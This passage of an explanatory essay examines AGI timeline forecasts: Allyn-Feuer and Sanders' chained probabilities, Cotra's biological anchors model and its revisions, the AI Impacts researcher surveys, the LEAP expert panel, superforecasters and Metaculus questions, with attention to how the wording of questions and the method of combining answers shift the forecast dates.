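A forecaster who does claim to know what is missing can get a far lower probability. Davidson gives an example using Laplace's rule. If AGI still needs three independent breakthroughs, and each has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2036, the chance of getting all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

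Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used this approach in their 2023 contest entry. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had done well in several forecasting competitions. They listed ten things that must go right by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
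| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
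| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The total is much lower than Davidson's, even though the deadline is seven years later, but the two forecasts describe different events. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI to already be working on a large scale, including in physical jobs. Their first three steps come closest to Davidson's definition of AGI, and the probabilities of those steps multiply to 3.8 percent.

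Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps with a 90 percent chance each have only a 35 percent chance of all happening, and small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If the doubt about each step in their estimate is twice as large as it should be, the 60 percent becomes 80, the 40 becomes 70, and so on, and the total rises thirtyfold, from 0.4 percent to 12 percent.

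Each estimate must also assume success in all the earlier steps. If AI can already learn faster than people and work for less than $25 an hour, it can help to design robots and power stations, so those steps become more likely. Treating the steps as independent can make the calculation fail badly. In Davidson's example, researchers have already made 997 of 1,000 necessary breakthroughs, but under that assumption their success doesn't change the estimated odds of making the last three. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to allow for such connections by assuming that a world close to transformative AI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today, but would also face a greater risk of war and regulation.

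A chain of steps can also leave out alternative routes. If AI can transform the world without one of the steps, that step should not lower the overall probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided this problem by keeping the steps general. The contest's demanding definition probably makes robots necessary, but AI that automates science could meet Karnofsky's earlier test without them.

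The software steps look much more likely at the end of 2026 than they did in 2023, because language models now handle much mental work. Developers also let models practise on many copies of a task at once, which is the kind of technique Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected fast learning to need. The second step is not complete, because the University of Sydney's complaint that AI cannot learn "on the run" still applies.

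The cost estimate is probably the most outdated. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started by estimating that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, at least 10,000 times Kurzweil's figure. They gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need somewhere within a factor of 10,000 of that. They also judged computers to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expected at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years. Their 16 percent now looks too low, because language models already do many skilled tasks at a screen for far less than $25 an hour, though a complete AGI might cost more.

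Less has changed in the other steps. Robots are still much further from human performance than software is. Nothing has derailed AI so far, but most of the period to 2043 lies ahead, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the political dangers to grow as AGI came closer. Even if the first three steps were certain, multiplying their other seven estimates would give only 10 percent. Leaving out the robot step as well would raise that to 17 percent.

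## 2036 in the biological anchors model

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, written for Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) built her forecast around one bottleneck, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a transformative AI model. By "transformative" she meant a model that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, from 3 percent a year to 30. She used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much training compute such a model would need, then estimated when someone could afford it. Her forecast gave transformative AI a 17 or 18 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and even odds by about 2050.

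### Six estimates of the training compute

Nobody knew how much compute such a model would take, so Cotra made six estimates, all assuming 2020 algorithms, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, learning from tasks of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
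| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, learning from tasks of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, learning from tasks of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

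The three horizon anchors carry most of the weight and share one formula:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the number of operations the model performs while taking in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra estimated 10¹⁵ for the brain and allowed ten times as much for a less efficient machine. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. She estimated P from the proportions of existing networks at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of connections in a human brain. 1,700 × P^0.8 is the estimated number of examples the model must learn from.

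H, the effective horizon length, is how long the model has to work before its developers can tell whether a change to it helped. A few seconds may be enough for a customer-service model, because a bad reply is obvious. But Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Developers might have to watch two models learn something for months to tell which one learns better, much as natural selection took generations to favor better learners.

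She also saw ways to shorten the horizon. People could reward sensible intermediate steps, developers could break a long argument into short pieces, and habits learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones. She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

For the medium-horizon anchor, H is about nine hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. The central values give

10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵

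Cotra used a range for each number instead of a single value, and her median was about seven times lower, at 3 × 10³⁴ operations. A dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so a training run of this size would have cost about 4,000 times the world's yearly economic output.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation done by all creatures' brains instead of using the formula. She assumed that 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with about the brainpower of a nematode worm, or 10⁴ operations per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, this comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

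She was sceptical of the lifetime and genome anchors because both implied that AI companies could cheaply do things they had not yet done. A brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32, only ten times as many as DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Even after she raised the estimate a thousandfold, the lifetime anchor implied that a company might already have been able to train a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. The genome anchor implied that about $2 million of training could produce a model that learns new video games as fast as a person, and nobody had done that either.

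### From operations to a year

In the model, three trends eventually make such a training run affordable. Cotra assumed that the largest run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years, until it approached 1 percent of the largest country's output. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

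A simplified version of the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, where the requirement halves every two years, goes as follows. In 2025 a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. Five years of better algorithms have cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 5 × 10³³. The requirement is still 13 million times too large, which is 23.7 doublings. Each year closes

1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2 = 1.4 doublings

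from spending, prices and algorithms respectively, so the gap takes 23.7/1.4 ≈ 17 years to close. The training run becomes affordable in 2042.

The next table changes only the rate of algorithmic progress, starting from 2020.

| Time for the compute requirement to halve | Yearly gain in efficiency | Year the run becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3× | 2045 |
| 2 years (Cotra's assumption) | 1.4× | 2042 |
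| 16 months | 1.7× | 2039 |
| 1 year | 2× | 2036 |
| 7.6 months | 3× | 2032 |

By comparison, if the estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ is ten times too high or too low, the date moves by only 2.4 years. Errors in Kurzweil's brain estimate had a similarly small effect on his date.

The table leaves out the limits that Cotra put on each trend. She assumed that better algorithms could reduce the requirement for this anchor by a factor of 1,000 at most. Under that ceiling, the date is 2043 for every halving time of two years or less, because faster progress only reaches the ceiling sooner. At a threefold gain each year, algorithms would have reached it in 2026. Correcting her rate therefore brings the date forward from 2043 only if the ceiling is raised as well.

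### The 17 percent for 2036

The medium-horizon anchor contributes little to the chance by 2036. The short-horizon anchor needs 3,000 times less compute. By the same calculation, with the slower algorithmic progress Cotra assumed for this anchor, it becomes affordable around the end of 2035. It has a 20 percent weight and roughly even odds of being affordable by 2036, so it contributes about 10 percentage points to the model's total of 17 or 18. The lifetime anchor can add up to 5 more. The model's figure for 2036 therefore mostly reflects the chance that AI can learn what matters from short tasks.

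*Grokking bioanchors*, an illustrated guide from Epoch AI, gives the whole model's probability of transformative AI as 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The probability can never exceed 90 percent, because the model assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if none of the anchors is high enough.

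These are probabilities that the compute will be affordable, not that somebody will have built the AI. Cotra thought the model was too optimistic about the near future, when regulation or some other unforeseen obstacle could cause delays, and too pessimistic about the distant future, by which time researchers would probably have found other routes. Her own figure for 2036 was a little lower than the model's. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave her 2020 conclusions as roughly 15 percent by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and said that both had been close to her overall view.

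The 2036 figure also depends on how Cotra combined the anchors. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman's main criticism of the draft concerns its "ecumenical" approach. If one anchor points to 10³¹ operations and another to 10⁴¹, Cotra divides the probability between them. A statistician who treated them as two equally noisy measurements of one quantity would settle near 10³⁶, leaving almost no chance for 2036. Cotra's choice seems better here, since the anchors are rival theories and the truth need not lie between them.

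### 35 percent, then 50

By August 2022, Cotra had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent and moved her median to 2040. She raised the probability even though two of the sixteen years between her earlier forecast and 2036 had already passed.

Her most important reason was that she now required less of transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured AI that could do nearly all the work of scientists, but she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, automated researchers working ten times as fast would need only one. Writing and testing code also suits short-horizon training, so she no longer thought the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people.

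She had also underestimated, nearly tenfold, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Newer chips were about 2.5 times better, the rental price she had used was about 2.5 times what large companies paid, and those companies kept their chips busier than she had assumed. In the worked example, this correction makes the date a little over two years earlier.

Cotra's new forecast gave a 35 percent chance by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. Readers found it odd that the chance rose by almost 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 but by only 1 point a year over the next decade. Cotra replied that spending on AI was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep doing so for decades. Her critics agreed that there would be a slowdown but doubted that anyone could know it would come in 2040. She also acknowledged pressures on her own judgement. Large revisions would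 make her earlier work look worse, which could make her revise too slowly, but most of her friends already believed in early dates, which could push her the other way.

In a published discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in November 2023, Cotra gave a median of about 13 years, or 2036. She was again forecasting a different event, the point at which AI could do 99 percent of the jobs that people did entirely remotely in 2023. Three years earlier, she had thought success by 2036 was unlikely. Now 2036 was her even-odds date, partly because the test was easier.

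### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the amount of computation an AI needs depends on what researchers know and can't be inferred from how much the brain uses. Nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane at any price, but many engineers could by 1920, even though birds were the same in both years. He expected new ideas to make Cotra's extrapolation irrelevant in the same way.

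The record of similar forecasts supported Yudkowsky's view. Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In *Bio Anchors*, Alexander (2022) paraphrases Yudkowsky as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

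In Alexander's account, Open Philanthropy's side replies that the same method would also have given a date around 2050 in earlier years. This answers the objection that such dates always move later as time passes, but the method could be consistently wrong.

Karnofsky gave a better reply in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. Cotra's model describes an unusually crude way to build AI, by training one enormous network through trial and error. If that would work by 2050, a cleverer method could only bring the date forward. Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound" because the crude method might fail at any scale, or might need training tasks that nobody can set up. This defence also removes most of the model's value for estimating the chance of AI by 2036, since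 a latest plausible date around 2050 is compatible with almost any chance of an earlier one.

### Which inputs held

In February 2026 Scott Alexander returned to the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Cotra had been right on the main point, that AI would improve because companies built enormous data centres and that progress would be steady enough to measure. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky described had replaced deep learning. The nearest candidate was letting models reason for longer before they answer, a technique introduced around 2024, but Alexander considered it too small a change to count.

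But he also thought Yudkowsky was right about the direction. Yudkowsky argued that if deep learning looked likely to take until the 2050s, people would look for a better method and probably find one sooner, so AI would come earlier than Cotra thought. This is a good argument for a date earlier than hers, but it doesn't help in choosing one.

Alexander traced the error to the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it. He relied on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's later version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but by Epoch AI's figures it grew 10.7-fold.

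Their forecasts for spending and for the price of computation were close. They had not accounted for companies also running each training job for longer, which helped raise the growth in raw compute to 3.6-fold a year. The largest error was in the forecast for algorithms. Cotra had expected their efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, but it tripled each year. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall. In the worked example, correcting only the forecast for algorithms and lifting the ceiling on their efficiency moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Correcting the growth in raw compute as well moves it to 2030, the same year Crox got when he put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model.

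Cotra based her rate mainly on one study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early network, fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. Later work showed that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is faster on hard ones, where more of the easy improvements remain. AlexNet's task was easy by then, so Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction. But even the unadjusted 16 months would have given 2039 in the example, so most of the error came from the evidence she used. The true rate is still uncertain, but *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates it at about 4.5-fold a year.

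Cotra had warned readers that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argued in 2022 that she had put most of her effort into the compute requirement and relatively little into the three trends. The blogger Nostalgebraist had made a similar point, that a model with many parts can depend on one or two rough guesses. He mainly criticized the forecast for the falling price of computation, which turned out to be one of the better forecasts, but he also mentioned algorithms.

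Cotra's inputs still look good compared with those of superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters about some of the same trends. When Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put their answers into Cotra's model, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090, mainly because they expected spending on the largest training run to double only every 8.4 years. They had forecast that the most expensive run would cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but the actual figure had already passed that when Hadshar wrote in mid-2023. They were closer than Cotra on algorithmic progress, forecasting that the compute needed for a given level of performance would halve every 1.6 years, although their question covered only image recognition.

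A wrong guess about one trend need not have ruined the forecast if Cotra had treated it as uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had entered the speed of algorithmic progress and of falling prices as fixed numbers. Her range for the compute requirement spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude, but the date when it would be met also depended on those two trends. If she had given equal weight to halving times of two years and 7.6 months, with no ceiling, the medium-horizon anchor would have pointed to 2042 or 2032 with equal probability. Instead, according to Astral Codex Ten, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

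The recalculated date of 2030 is also weaker support for the method than it seems. AGI has not arrived, so Alexander could only compare 2030 with what people believed in early 2026, and those people had seen the same rapid progress that went into the new inputs. Kokotajlo recalls that when Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he adjusted it and got a median of about 2030. A critic asked him why, if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, he did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he accepted that people tend to choose inputs that suit their existing views.

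## 2047 and 2050: asking researchers and forecasters

A forecaster can ask many people when they expect AI to reach a milestone instead of building a model. A survey of AI researchers gave 2047, and a panel of experts gave 2050. Each respondent gives several numbers, so the forecaster has to turn the answers into a single year. The wording of the questions and the method of combining the answers can each move that year by decades.

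### From three answers to a curve

Müller and Bostrom ran the best-known early survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, including attendees of AGI conferences and the 100 most cited AI researchers, and 170 replied. Each respondent named the years by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing. The median answer for 50 percent was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave dates centuries away. The median also varied by group; it was 2040 among the AGI conference attendees and 2050 among the most cited researchers.

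AI Impacts has since run larger surveys. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences, so its staff don't have to decide who counts as an expert.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

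The 2023 survey had more respondents mainly because AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. The wider pool doesn't explain the earlier dates, since Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

The surveys use two question formats. Half of the respondents are given probabilities and fill in years, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey, while the other half estimate the probability of HLMI within given periods, for instance 10, 20 and 40 years. Respondents give three points on the same curve in both formats, so the two should lead to the same date.

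*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the 2023 answers differed depending on whether people filled in a year or a probability. People who filled in a year typically gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 20 years. People who filled in a probability typically gave 30 percent within 20 years and 50 percent within 40. Grace and colleagues calculated a separate date from each format and got 17 years from one and 34 from the other, or roughly 2040 and 2057. They did not know which format was more accurate, so they weighted both equally, which makes the 2047 date partly a compromise between the two.

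Three points do not make a complete forecast. To estimate the probabilities for other years, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a curve often used for waiting times, with a long tail for late dates. The chance that the event happens around t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k controls the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period. For every calendar year, they then took the average of all the respondents' probabilities that HLMI would have arrived by then. This average reaches 50 percent in 2047, though few respondents need have named that year themselves.

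A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points exactly but usually not three. Most of the original fits were acceptable, but Adamczewski found some very poor ones. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, or odds of nine to one, while the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, or thousands to one. When he used curves that pass through all three points instead, the combined forecast hardly changed.

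The method of averaging has a larger effect. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90, 10 and 5 percent. The mean is 35 percent, but the median is 10. If they put the chance by 2100 at 100, 95 and 30 percent, the mean is 75 and the median is 95. In the survey too, the mean is higher than the median for early dates, because a minority expects HLMI very soon, and lower for late dates, because another minority doubts it will come even after a long time.

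Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give a useless result, because a handful of people typed in enormous numbers. Among respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of full automation, the mean answer was about 784,000 years from now.

### Thirteen years earlier in fourteen months

The date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. Even the question format that produced later dates in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, closer than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

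Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the researchers expected 21 earlier than before and 11 later, and the average date moved one year earlier. Since 2016, the dates for most tasks had moved later. The 13-year shift in the HLMI date is hard to explain if the tasks that lead up to it came only one year closer. Respondents may have expected progress to speed up after the tasks on the list, but the general mood about AI in 2023 may also have influenced their HLMI forecasts.

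The narrow band around the average forecast in the published graph shows how precisely the survey measured that average. It shrank in 2023 because more people answered, not because they agreed. Of those who gave a year for even odds of HLMI, 15 percent put it 7 years away or less and another 15 percent at least 50 years away. Many seem not to have realised how much their colleagues' views differed. When Grace and colleagues asked how far respondents disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44 percent answered "Not much".

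### The 69 years between tasks and jobs

In all three surveys, the date for full automation was more than 60 years later than the date for HLMI. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. If anything, HLMI should come later, because it also covers tasks that are nobody's job.

According to *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a post on LessWrong, AI Impacts randomly assigned people a question about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor. The two groups should therefore have held similar views. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the one about full automation.

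The questions also differed in their assumptions. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" only in the HLMI question, so those who expected a war or some other disaster could account for it only in the question about jobs. But this can't explain much of the gap. The survey's forecasts put the chance of full automation by 2037 at 10 percent and the chance of HLMI by then at about 31 percent. For disasters alone to explain that difference, respondents would have had to see a two-thirds chance of one stopping progress within 14 years.

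The questions that came just before probably mattered more. People in the full automation group first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, while the HLMI group was not asked to think of the hardest task. The most common suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. The full automation group had therefore just thought of a job that seemed unusually hard to automate when they reached the main question, and full automation can't happen until even the hardest job is automated.

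Grace and colleagues suggest other explanations but do not know which is right. Respondents may think of a job as including physical work even when they don't think of a task that way. They may also have estimated when companies would actually replace all their workers, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

The survey also supports a third date, about 2042. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same speed, the typical area will reach human-level performance in 19 years. This calculation assumes no acceleration, although 60 percent of respondents thought their area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it, and only 17 percent thought it had progressed faster in the first half.

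The wording also has a large effect on forecasts for 2036. A straight line between 20 percent in 2031 and 50 percent in 2047 gives about a 29 percent chance of HLMI by 2036, while the chance of full automation by then is just under 10 percent. The same survey could therefore be used to support Karnofsky's "at least 10 percent" or a figure three times as high.

### 2073: the same answers, combined differently

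Most people who cite a date from the survey choose the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

He argued that the two questions should be treated as different wordings of one question, and pooled all the answers, giving equal weight to tasks and jobs. He also used his more flexible curves and took the median instead of the mean.

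| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

In this table, the original method puts a 50 percent chance of full automation at 2110, six years earlier than the published figure. The combined forecast reaches 80 percent sooner than either separate forecast because of the median, which gives no extra weight to the people who expect to wait thousands of years.

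Adamczewski was only moderately confident that combining the questions was an improvement, and had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. His 2073 summarizes the researchers' answers more fairly than 2047 alone, but it isn't necessarily a better forecast. Averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and if the jobs question misled people, including it makes the date less accurate.

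He would prefer to drop the single year and say that surveyed experts consider full automation unlikely (20 percent) by 2048 but probable (80 percent) by 2103. He also recommends showing how much they disagree. A quarter of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1 percent, and another quarter put it above 60 percent.

### The 85 percent who did not answer

About 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not take part. One reader commenting on Grace's summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), doubted the value of a survey with such a low response rate. The reader suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI had not opened the survey and would have answered differently.

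A low response rate does harm only if the missing people hold different views, but then it can do a lot. Suppose those who answer give HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 on average, and those who don't would have given it 30 percent. The average for the whole field is then

0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30 = 33 percent

Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, replied to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote before the group released the results of its 2024 survey. AI Impacts paid people to take part, often $50 each, and sent many reminders. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have decided whether to take part based on the subject. About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end. A response rate of 15 percent is fairly normal for a survey with about 20,000 invitations, and a similar survey of AI researchers had a rate of only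 4 percent.

The group also looked up details about people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were somewhat less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier. Women were also less likely to reply, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. These checks make a large bias less likely, though people who replied could still hold different opinions from people with the same background who didn't.

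Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts therefore did not dominate the survey, but most of the answers came from people who knew a lot about AI and had given little thought to its timing. The large wording effects are consistent with this, since someone with a firm opinion about the date would not move it by 17 years when asked for a year instead of a probability.

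### 2050 if it happens at all

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to get more considered answers by questioning the same people repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The organisers' report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), describes the survey wave of April and May 2026.

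In this survey, AGI is a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote describes the test as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be harder.

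The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

The heading above these results gives the experts' "median forecast" as 2050 but omits the condition attached to it. Accounting for that condition requires multiplying each probability by 80 percent.

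| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts therefore thought it more likely than not that the panel would not have recognised AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (50/80). That is halfway between the conditional chances of 50 percent for 2050 and 75 percent for 2065, so linear interpolation gives a date of about 2057. The overall chance by 2036 must be below 20 percent, and is probably about 15 percent.

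The date of 2057 is approximate. It assumes a straight line between 2050 and 2065, but the true curve may bend. It also combines the medians of two separate answers, 80 percent and 2050, which may not come from the same people. Suppose a panel has three experts. One gives AGI a 60 percent chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2050, another gives 80 percent and 2040, and the third gives 95 percent and 2060. The medians are again 80 percent and 2050. If each expert's uncertainty has the same spread as the panel's, their even-odds dates are after 2065, about 2047 and about 2062. The middle date is 2062, five years later than the 2057 calculated from the two medians.

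The LEAP test for AGI is much easier than the test for HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks and lets it cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered two and a half years after the AI Impacts survey, and AI improved enormously in between. Even so, the panel's date is about ten years later. Part of the difference arises because the panel had to forecast when a majority would agree that AGI exists, and experts may argue for years about whether a system qualifies. Part of it probably also comes from who was asked and how the questions were worded, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys.

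The experts look less cautious in their answers to another question in the same wave. They placed AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. On average they gave a 24 percent chance to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10, which Silver reserves for events like the rise of humans. So they saw a 35 percent chance that within 14 years AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, which is close to the definition of transformative AI. Yet they gave AGI only a 20 percent chance by 2039. They may believe AI can transform the world before it meets the panel's test for AGI. The comparison is also rough, because the 35 percent is based on averages and the 20 percent on medians.

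### 23 percent of the panel, not a 23 percent chance

A question about the panel's future opinion can easily cause confusion, as an earlier LEAP result shows. In the first wave, in 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer by itself. Panelists were asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, and their average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent. *Introducing LEAP* reported this as the average expert seeing "a 23% chance" of rapid progress.

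An expected share of votes differs from a probability, because two experts can expect the same share but disagree about how likely an outcome is to win. Suppose one expert is sure that the outcome will be ambiguous and that a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a one in four chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to. Both answer 25 percent, though the first doesn't expect "rapid" to win the vote at all.

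Readers objected to the announcement in November 2025. A co-author of the report at first defended treating the figures as probabilities, arguing that the panel's eventual verdict stands in for the truth, a method that also lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. By early December the institute had changed the wording in both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario.

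Critics also thought even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The author replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, while the critics considered that scenario close to AGI. Readers who disagree this much about a page of description are unlikely to agree on what "AGI" means.

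The 2026 question avoids the mistake because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panelists must still predict each other's judgments, so an expert who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will deny it until 2040 should answer 2040.

### Superforecasters in 2022 and 2026

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also used a person's future opinion as the test, asking forecasters when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this about a one in five chance by 2050 and about three in four by 2100.

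In 2026 superforecasters' conditional median for AGI was 2047, which implies an overall chance of a little over 40 percent by 2050. That is roughly double their forecast of four years earlier. Their forecast for 2100 rose only from about 75 to 80 percent, so the main change was that they expected AGI sooner. The two sets of forecasts used different tests for AGI, though, and one philosopher may decide it has arrived sooner than half of a large panel does.

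Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on short-range questions about politics and world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did.

### Metaculus and the problem of copying

Anyone can enter a forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus and change it at any time, so the forecast date moves continuously instead of once every few years. Metaculus has two main questions about AGI. The weaker version requires a single system to pass a fairly easy Turing test, solve puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger version requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to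 expose it, score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems, and be able to assemble a model car from its instructions.

These tests are more exact than "every task" or "most panelists agree", but they can measure the wrong thing. A system could transform office work but fail the stronger test because nobody had connected it to a robot that can build a model car. A company with a capable system may also have no reason to spend time on Montezuma's Revenge, so the forecast date partly depends on whether someone runs the test.

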